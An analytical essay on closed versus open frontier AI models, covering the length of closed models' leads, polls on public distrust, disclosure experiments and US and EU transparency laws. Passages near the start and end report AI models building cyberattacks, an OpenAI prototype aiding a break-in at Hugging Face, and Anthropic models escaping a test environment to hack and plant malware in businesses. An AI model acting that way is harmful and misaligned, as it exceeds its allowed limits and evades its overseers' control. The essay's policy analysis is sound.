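The restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April gave defenders a head start. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. If their comparison is right, the head start lasted less than six months. In June, Anthropic had expected it to take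 another 6 to 12 months for many companies to have such models.

Defenders cannot use all of that time either, because a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### What stays secret after an open model catches up

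An open model can match a closed model's score without revealing how the closed model was made. DeepSeek-V3 scored well above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024, but that didn't help people find out whether their writing was in GPT-4's training data. An equally capable open model also doesn't help scientists who want to study a particular closed model. The length of the closed lead therefore doesn't measure how long these people have to wait.

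A developer can also reuse its secret methods in its next model after rivals match the current one. A short lead in test scores can therefore come with a lasting advantage in knowledge, so the developer's gains no longer match builders' losses.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects predicts that closed companies may also pull ahead by training models directly on users' feedback. A company that runs its own model can see when users reject an answer and adjust the model accordingly. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers usually can't see this, although Moonshot and other open developers also run their own services.

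The developer can also use its best model to build the next one, sometimes before outsiders have access to that model. Suppose an unreleased model lets the developer's staff do 18 months of ordinary research in a year, while a follower using public models does 15 months' worth. The leader then gains three months of ordinary progress on the follower every year. Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 because of this kind of advantage.

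The public figures do not show leaders pulling away like this, but measuring the lag in months could hide it. Mowshowitz thought K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models had been, but added that "the months are denser now". If the frontier advanced twice as fast, the same four-month lag would cover twice as much progress.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public comparisons date a closed model from when customers can use it, but its developer may have had it for much longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public test results, and says that leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include an AI "co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May 2026, but mark it as unreleased and give it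 no score.

Mythos is an example of how much this can matter. Raschka dates the level that Amazon's Ergo reached to 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which gives Ergo a lag of 175 days at release. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 63 days before Fable 5. If the preview was already as strong as Fable 5, the lag was about 238 days, or nearly eight months. Anthropic had been using the preview to search for software flaws for several weeks before the announcement. These comparisons leave out the unreleased OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

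In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave outsiders a rare look at the company's internal progress by publishing the perplexity of its models, including one it had not released. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next token in a text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

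That gap is good evidence that OpenAI has something better than it sells, but nobody can convert it into months of lead. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar values even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot simply add the hidden months to the public lead, because open-weight developers have unreleased models too.

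Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the data and remarked that it had shared more than Anthropic had.

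## Whether secrecy is why the public distrusts AI companies

A short closed lead helps people who build on AI, but it doesn't address the other complaint, that secrecy makes ordinary people distrust and resent AI companies. Polls show a lot of distrust, particularly in the United States, but hardly any include questions about secrecy. Comparisons between countries, companies and years provide little evidence that secrecy is the main cause.

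### How much distrust there is

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

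Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans how much they trust "businesses" to use AI responsibly, a category that includes banks and supermarkets as well as OpenAI. In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% the year before (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Someone can trust a company and still want it to slow down, so this result doesn't by itself show distrust, though people often cite it as evidence of distrust.

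Opinion of AI is more favorable in much of the world. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in the spring of 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, although 52% said the products made them nervous. An average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed.

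Many Americans have no view of particular developers. The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing". In March and April 2026, 44% had no opinion of OpenAI and 73% had none of Anthropic (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The engineers who were furious with Anthropic in June were reacting to a company about which most of the public had no opinion.

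### The reasons people give

Jobs come up in almost every poll. In Gallup's, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed after taking part in the Associated Press's poll, pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway where he works (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Privacy is another common worry. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

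Morning Consult came closest to asking why people distrust the developers themselves. On 6 May 2026 it asked 1,048 American adults which statements about US AI companies they agreed with.

| Statement about AI companies | Agree |
|---|---|
| People have used their products to spread misinformation | 39% |
| Their products threaten jobs | 38% |
| They downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% |
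| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% |
| They train AI on people's data without clear consent | 32% |
| They are moving too fast | 31% |
| They are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% |
| Their leaders are credible and trustworthy | 12% |

The 13% score for being upfront is weaker evidence of a complaint about secrecy than it seems, because even the most popular favourable statement got only 31% agreement. A company could also publish its weights and still downplay risks or train on data without consent. None of the 32 statements was about companies keeping their models or methods secret, so nobody could choose that as a reason.

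The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked whether businesses were being transparent enough about how they use AI. It found that 76% said no and 12% said yes (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The split was 73% to 13% in April 2025, when a commentator in Quinnipiac's press release blamed companies that "keep their AI practices behind closed doors".

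However, the question was about businesses that use AI, most of which have no frontier model to hide. People were probably thinking of cases such as an insurer that lets software reject claims. Other polls are consistent with this. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76% of respondents want companies to say when AI makes decisions about customers, and the same share want employers to say when AI evaluates workers or applicants. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of people across 30 countries thought companies should have to disclose that a product uses AI. A developer could satisfy all of these people while keeping its weights, training data and methods secret.

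Quinnipiac also asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people distrusted AI companies mainly because they lacked information. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and critics of the industry may read more about AI.

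Polls conflict on whether transparency would help. In 2024, Gallup gave Americans a list of actions businesses could take to reduce concerns about AI, and 57% chose transparency about how businesses use it. No other action got more than 34%. In a later survey by the consultancy Caliber, reported in *What Companies Need to Know About AI's Trust Problem*, 25% of respondents agreed that they were more likely to trust a company that is transparent about how it uses AI, while 31% disagreed and 39% were neutral.

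Both results can be right. Gallup's respondents could pick the best option from a list without expecting it to work. Caliber asked whether it would work, and most people did not say it would. Neither question measured how people behave when a company actually opens up.

### Comparing countries, companies and years

Secrecy alone cannot explain why trust in ChatGPT varies so widely between countries, because OpenAI withholds the same weights, data and methods from all of them. Morning Consult measures net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries by subtracting the percentage of people who distrust it from the percentage who trust it. In its 2026 report, net trust was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 56 in Brazil and 47 in South Korea, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain, 7 in Australia and 3 in Canada.

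Net trust in ChatGPT was also low outside the rich English-speaking countries, at only 10 or 11 in Sweden and the Netherlands and 13 in Russia, so Laughlin is too narrow in describing distrust as almost entirely a problem of those countries. More people trusted ChatGPT than didn't in all 28 countries, so calling it distrusted in any of them is an exaggeration.

Some of the gap may come from survey bias. People in some countries give more favourable answers to any question, and online panels in poorer countries tend to contain too many young, urban graduates. But these biases would not explain changes within a country over time. In the year to April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 10 in India, and fell by 3 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia.

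A critic of closed development could reply that secrecy angers people only where they are already suspicious of large companies. The comparison can't rule this out, but it does mean that something other than secrecy must explain why Canadians and Nigerians feel so differently.

General trust in institutions doesn't explain distrust of AI well either. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark, where 67% tend to trust the national parliament, with Romania, where 25% do. On a seven-point scale, Romanians' trust in AI averaged 4.1 and Danes' 3.8. The scores come from a study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, which also estimated what trust in AI depends on across 47 countries. Confidence in how organisations develop and regulate AI had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for worry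 about risks. The 0.62 is partly circular, because people who have confidence in the developers will naturally trust what they make. Still, people's confidence in whoever is in charge of AI seems to matter more than their particular fears.

Another way to test whether secrecy explains the distrust is to compare companies within one country. The table uses Morning Consult's American figures for March and April 2026. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

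| Brand | Weights of its flagship model | Trust | Distrust | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Closed | 38% | 15% | 72% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 17% | 9% | 65% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| Meta AI | Open until 8 April | 38% | 30% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 16% | 16% | 50% |

DeepSeek and Meta, the two brands that had published their best weights, did worst. Americans have other reasons to be wary of them, because DeepSeek is Chinese and Meta owns Facebook, so openness may have helped a little but not enough to outweigh those reasons. These results also don't show what effect fuller disclosure would have, because DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as a group scored below the closed developers on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM, which had the highest score on the index, isn't on Morning Consult's list of leading AI brands.

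Companies that disclose less are not consistently less trusted either. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the two lowest scores on the Index and is the fifth most distrusted of the roughly 3,200 brands that Morning Consult tracks in the United States. This is what the critics would predict, though Musk's own reputation could explain it. Google earned no points for basic information about its model, yet Gemini gained six points of net trust in a year, more than any other leading AI brand.

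Artificial intelligence is the tenth most distrusted of Morning Consult's 198 brand categories. Among people who know a typical AI brand, 25.5% distrust it. The figure for prescription medicines is slightly higher, at 25.9%, even though American law requires their manufacturers to list ingredients and side effects.

If secrecy drives distrust, trust should also rise in years when companies disclose more. The next table compares the Index's average score with Gallup's measure of trust in businesses. Bentley University's *Americans don’t trust the way businesses use AI* puts the distrustful share at 77% in 2024, leaving 23%. The 2023 figure is inferred from a remark by Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, that trust had risen by 50% in the two years to 2025.

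| Year | Average Transparency Index score | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | about 21% |
| 2024 | 58 | 23% |
| 2025 | 41 | 31% |
| 2026 | not yet published | 27% |

Trust rose most in the year when disclosure fell. But the two move together with a one-year delay, since a high disclosure score in 2024 was followed by high trust in 2025, and a lower score in 2025 by lower trust in 2026. Three pairs of numbers can fit many explanations, and part of the score's fall from 58 to 41 came from changes in how the researchers scored companies. Giansiracusa credited the earlier rise in trust to people's own experience with AI, better technology and more good uses for it. Answers to Pew's question, which mentions companies that develop AI, did not change between 2024 and 2026.

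Pew's longest series points to a cause other than secrecy. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. OpenAI published its unusually secretive report on GPT-4 during that jump, but ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, was also making AI familiar to the public in those months. Concern did not fall when companies disclosed more in 2024, and it did not rise much after Anthropic hid a restriction in Claude Fable 5. Pew's survey of 22 to 28 June 2026, two weeks after that affair, found 52% more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier.

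The hardest evidence to reconcile with the secrecy explanation is a partisan shift in American opinion. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in AI companies fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. The companies disclosed the same things to both groups. Perhaps Democrats came to associate the companies with Donald Trump's administration, which took office between the two surveys.

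### Experiments on disclosure

Experiments can isolate the effect of disclosure on trust. Most recent ones concern people who admit to using AI. Lucau and colleagues summarise 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure made the work seem less legitimate.

These experiments measure trust in a person who relied on AI rather than in a company that explains how it built a model. They still suggest that disclosure is risky for companies, because people react to what a company discloses as well as to its honesty.

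Newspapers face a similar problem. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Some articles had no note about AI, some had a one-line note, and some had a paragraph with a description of what the AI did, a statement that a human editor had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. Readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the articles were, and decided whether to subscribe to the fictional newspaper that published them.

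The single line made little difference to either measure, while the full paragraph lowered both. Yet about two-thirds of readers said they preferred the full paragraph. This may be why polls find such strong demand for transparency. People can sincerely want information that makes them trust an organisation less. The study had only 40 participants, so the result needs repeating, and the readers were judging a newspaper, not the maker of the AI.

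Prajod and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which readers trusted articles less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even though they rated the articles as accurate and fair. Listing each article's sources reduced the loss of trust. Unlike a label alone, a list of sources gives readers something to check.

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) bears more directly on openness about the system itself. Students in an online course graded one another's work, and software adjusted the marks. Some students saw only the final mark, some also received an explanation of how the software had calculated it, and some saw the explanation and the original marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had received the explanation without the original marks. Students who got the mark they expected trusted the system equally in every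 version.

If this carries over to AI companies, an explanation might calm people who already have a grievance but do little for everyone else. However, each student was asking about their own mark, and details of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 would not answer a similar personal question for most of the public.

Research on governments also gives little support to the idea that openness produces trust. When a government publishes its decisions, people can see which ones they disagree with. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, ran matching experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had only a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea.

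### Trust and trustworthiness

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that deception, rather than secrecy, destroys trust. She observed that public life had become more open without trust returning. People trust doctors and friends who keep secrets, but they stop trusting anyone who lies to them. Publishing everything can even make deception easier, because an organisation that expects everyone to read its words will choose safe and uninformative ones.

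O'Neill wanted institutions to worry less about being trusted and more about being trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable. The public should get evidence that it can check and judge for itself. In a later talk she gave the example of a shop that takes back goods without argument. Customers have a good reason to trust the shop without seeing its accounts, because it bears the cost if its goods disappoint them.

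On this view, releasing a long technical document does little to earn a company trust if hardly anyone can test its claims. A company that kept its methods secret but let outsiders decide whether a model was safe to release might earn more. Many Americans seem to agree. In research published by Gallup and a technology policy group in 2025, majorities favoured independent expert testing of AI systems and government regulation.

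The reply to O'Neill is that nobody can check conduct they can't see. Someone who uses ChatGPT can tell whether it answers a question well, but not whether OpenAI trained it on private messages or played down a dangerous test result. Critics of secrecy worry about this kind of conduct, and a dishonest company could easily hide it. Anthropic's customers learned of the hidden restriction in Fable only because the company had written it down.

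A weaker form of O'Neill's argument still holds despite this reply, because she asked for information that people can check and never defended hiding misconduct. The disagreement is about who should receive the information. The public did not need to read page 13 of Anthropic's safety document, because a few specialists read it, understood it and complained on the public's behalf. Disclosure can therefore keep a company honest even if it never changes poll results.

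A fall in trust after disclosure is therefore not always a harm. If a company publishes its training sources and people discover that it broke its own rules, they should trust it less. The polls don't measure how much trust the companies deserve.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people trust an AI company less because it is secretive. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used experiments within surveys. They conclude that trust depends on institutions and circumstances as well as on the technology, but these influences are hard to separate with a survey that asks everyone the same questions.

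A simple experiment could test whether secrecy causes distrust. Researchers could describe an imaginary AI company to several thousand people, randomly giving each person one of three versions with the same product, prices, safety record and nationality. In the first, the company keeps its weights, data and methods secret. In the second, it publishes only the weights. In the third, it keeps the weights secret but publishes its training sources and safety tests. Participants would then say how much they trusted the company, whether they resented it, and whether they would use its product.

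If 40% trusted the secretive company, the researchers would need about 1,500 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference (roughly 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.05). That is about 4,500 people in all, fewer than Pew interviewed in February.

A fourth version could describe a journalist exposing something the company was hiding. Much of the anger at Anthropic came from people who felt it had deceived them, and this version would separate the effect of deception from that of ordinary secrecy. It would test both O'Neill's distinction and the critics' claim.

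The experiment would measure first impressions of a company that doesn't exist, whereas resentment of a real one can build up over years. Morning Consult may already have the data for a more realistic test. It asks Americans about AI brands every day, so it could compare how trust in Meta AI changed after 8 April 2026, when Meta stopped publishing the weights of its best model, with how trust in Gemini or Copilot changed over the same weeks. The difference would probably be small, because few people who use Meta AI know what weights are.

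## Opening some parts and keeping others closed

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, already keeps the weights of its flagship model secret but publishes much else about it. It had one of the three highest scores on the 2025 Transparency Index. It told Wan and colleagues how much computing, energy and water it had used in training, and that the model had cost $7 million to $8 million to build. By contrast, Alibaba let anyone download its model but earned no points for disclosing risks.

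A developer therefore has several decisions to make about openness, and each has its own drawbacks and benefits different people. The table gives rough judgements of what would happen if a frontier developer opened one part of its newest model and kept the others closed.

| Part | Helps builders? | Answers distrust? | Costs the developer its lead? | Raises misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A lot | A little | A lot | Yes, if no open model is as capable |
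| Sources of training data | Mainly scientists and open developers | Yes, though some people may get angrier | A little | Hardly |
| Training method | Mainly people who train models | A little | A lot | Somewhat, by helping careless developers |
| Test results on abilities and risks | A little | Yes, if outsiders can check them | Hardly | Only if they include dangerous details |
| Rules and refusals | Somewhat | Yes | Hardly | A little |
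| Existence of internal models | Hardly | Yes | Somewhat | A little |

People who want to adapt a model, run it offline or study its inner workings gain the most from its weights. Publishing the weights does little to reduce distrust, because nobody can tell from them what the company knew about the risks. It also reduces the developer's sales and can help criminals, though both effects shrink once an open model of similar ability is available.

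Companies disclose less about the properties of their training data than about any other large topic on the Index. On average, they earned 15% of the points for disclosing the data's size, make-up and availability to outsiders, and eight of the 13 earned none. Fear of competitors explains only part of this. Copyright owners have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so a company that lists its sources may give evidence to the next person who sues. That risk is real, but it is a poor reason for society to accept the secrecy, because people whose work a company used unlawfully ought to be able to find out. Publishing the data itself would help scientists more than listing the sources, but a developer may have no right to republish other people's work.

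A training method is valuable to both builders and rivals because it saves them from repeating failed experiments. IBM disclosed the method for its Granite model and the cost, which was about $10 million. Of that, $4 million went on preparing data, $2 million on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the main training run, and $2 million on later training and experiments. A company with a $10 million model has much less of a lead to protect than one that spends $500 million on a single run, so IBM's example shows that full disclosure is possible, but not that a frontier company would lose little by it.

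Test results are easier to publish, but companies tend to publish the flattering ones. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of what their model could do, but only four tested its risks before release and reported the results when they released it. Wan and colleagues suggest that ability scores help to sell a product, while evidence of risks could bring lawsuits. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. When a company chooses the test, runs it and announces the score, people still have to trust the company. Some details should stay private. The questions and answers in a test about biological weapons, for example, might help somebody make one, but vetted outsiders can check them.

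Companies disclose their rules better than most other things, and all 13 list the uses they prohibit. Builders benefit from knowing in advance what a model will refuse. Explaining in detail how a filter works could help people get round it, but publishing the rule reveals much less, and Anthropic kept its restriction on Fable 5 after making it visible. Companies have accepted a similar distinction in security, where eight of the 13 described how they protect their weights from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

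News of an unreleased model helps builders plan, but they can't build on the model without access to it. The news also shows the public how far a company has got beyond the products it sells. Rivals learn from it too, and in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, knowing more about rivals usually made teams less careful. If the model is good at hacking, the news might also attract thieves.

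The arguments from investment and misuse therefore justify secrecy about weights and methods much better than secrecy about data sources, risk tests or internal models. Without losing much of its lead, a frontier developer could do a good deal to reduce distrust but far less to help builders.

### Access without the weights

Developers can help some outsiders without publishing the weights. In a 2022 paper that set out the idea of structured access, Toby Shevlane argued that a developer has to restrict how people use a model and stop them from removing the restrictions by altering or copying it. Both tasks are easier when the model stays on the developer's computers. Ordinary API customers have a mild form of structured access. The organisations that received Claude Mythos had a stricter form, because Anthropic chose them individually. Testers such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute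 also have a stricter form.

The weakness is that the developer decides who gets access. Of the 13 companies on the Index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give special access and roughly how many users in universities, companies, non-profits and governments have it. For the others, outsiders cannot judge whether the company chooses users fairly or leaves out its critics.

Research credits let scientists use an API without paying. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed that they offer them. The credits are useful to an academic who wants to put 100,000 questions to an expensive model, but they don't let anyone examine its internal workings.

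Outside testers also need legal protection, because checking whether people can trick a model into giving dangerous advice means trying to do it, which usually breaks the company's terms. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. The Index gives a point for disclosing a policy on safe harbours, one of seven points on monitoring a model after release. IBM earned all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. A safe harbour barely reduces a developer's lead, and it makes published safety claims more believable because outsiders can test them.

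Meta, Google and OpenAI also release older or smaller models. By the time a company releases an old model's weights, they have lost much of their commercial value, but also much of their value to builders, who can often use another open model instead. Scientists who study that particular model gain more, because they cannot use a substitute, and a model that millions of people used may still be worth studying two years later. A small model released alongside a closed flagship doesn't help scientists who want to study the flagship. Releasing old weights still has a disadvantage for the company, because they reveal the model's size and architecture, and its newer models may share the same design.

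### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to make some of these choices for the companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares the starting dates of three American state laws. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models before any of them took effect.

| Law | Starts | What developers must publish | What they must tell officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents involving the most powerful models |
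| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework; a report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and other documents on risk | Disclosure filings; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits | A safety framework; a report on each new model; an audit report | A registration statement; summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 72 hours |

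The European law is the only one of the four that requires developers to inform builders directly. Under Article 53, a developer must give businesses that build its model into their own products enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from this duty, and from the duty to document the model for regulators, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

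The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. The law bans materially false statements about these risks unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

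New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the final version places most of its duties on the largest developers.

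Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit, starting in 2028, of whether the company did what it promised. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company can require them to read these on its premises and not take copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted version and a summary.

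These laws give the public some information it could not previously count on. Companies can no longer release a frontier model in California without reporting on its catastrophic risks, or abandon a published safety promise without giving a reason. An older Californian law, summarised in SB 53, also requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems. The report on a new model must state any general restrictions on its use, so a company would now find it harder to justify leaving a restriction like Fable 5's out of its documents.

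Most information about unreleased models goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. These summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from public-records requests. The legislature exempted them because the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to keep the details of a recent security flaw private, but a weaker reason to hide whether a dangerous model exists.

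The laws also leave companies much control over what they publish. Developers can remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe what kind they removed and why. In Illinois, even state officials receive the audit report with the company's permitted redactions.

The American laws also do not cover what most people worry about. Polls show that Americans are afraid of losing their jobs and their privacy, while the required reports concern weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape control. A company could comply fully and still publish nothing about its effects on employment.

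SB 53 addresses part of Sneha Revanur's complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements. Companies may not stop employees who work on serious safety risks from taking concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the authority to act on them. The law does not protect telling a journalist.

The state laws give builders little more than basic product information. A report on a new model must list its supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. If so, the standard is for reporting on risk. None of the laws requires a company to publish its weights or training method, so they fall far short of the compulsory openness that could cause Xu and colleagues'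 openness trap.

### Reports that the public never sees

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to examine how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open developers such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI.

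The Partnership rated the leading organisations' progress as significant in sharing how people use their models, and moderate in supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and misuse, and sharing users' feedback. Other organisations lagged most in reporting incidents and misuse, where their progress was limited. People outside the companies now know more than ever about how customers use AI and which jobs it might affect, but they don't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. For example, developers report the child sexual abuse material they find, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown.

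These findings fit the warning about closed doors but do not prove it. The Partnership measured what companies publish and did not count how much they share privately, so its ratings can't show whether disclosure is moving from public to private. SB 53 increased both kinds of disclosure by requiring public frameworks and confidential reports. However, the gap the Partnership found is in disclosure about what goes wrong after a company builds a model, the area where the laws rely most on private reporting.

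Private reporting has advantages too. A company that finds a new way to break a model's safeguards can warn its rivals and the government before criminals hear of it, and it may be more candid if it knows the report won't be made public. Officials can still publish totals. California must produce an annual summary of incidents from January 2027, without naming the companies, and Illinois must do so from 2029. But so few companies are large enough to be covered that officials may have trouble giving details without revealing which one they mean.

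The Partnership also found that developers of open models have particular difficulty reporting their models' effects. A company that runs its own service can study how people use it without reading individual conversations, but one that has released the weights cannot see what most people do with them. Releasing weights can therefore leave the public knowing less about a model's effects, and a law that required full reporting on use would be hardest on the developers that had released the most.

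Confidential reports also depend on the company noticing the problem. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), two supporters of a federal bill on AI audits argue that the public learned about this summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly too strong for the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim had announced five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, but it fits Anthropic's case better. A contractor had mistakenly put one of its test systems online, and Anthropic's models had used the connection to hack three other businesses, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Anthropic found out only months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement.

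SB 53 was already in force, but it might not have required a report even if the companies had noticed at once. An incident counts only if it causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk materializes, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether models that escaped a restricted test environment meet the last condition. Any report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

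The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is partly a response to the objection that companies disclose selectively. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models under one national standard. Freedman and Hadfield explain that licensed outside organisations would judge whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They compare this to financial auditing, where a firm does not certify its own accounts. The comparison also suggests a weakness, because companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Illinois tries to limit this problem with rules on fees and financial interests, but a company could still prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

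Audits would make published claims more reliable, but they wouldn't give people anything to build with. People who want to build on AI need models that someone is willing to open.

### Public models and a research commons

A publicly funded developer has no investment to recover from customers, so it can publish everything unless it fears misuse. Switzerland published everything for its national model, Apertus, which two universities and the country's supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 40 times as many. The number of weights is only a rough guide to ability, but people would not choose Apertus for the work they do with frontier models.

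An open licence also doesn't give people the means to use a model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), examines what would qualify an AI system as a digital public good, a label that an international alliance gives to open technology that serves development. At the time of the report, the alliance had not yet certified any AI system. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that a system can have an open-source licence and remain out of reach because the data, computers and skills needed to run it are elsewhere. Officials of the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, add that requiring fully open data and weights could increase misuse.

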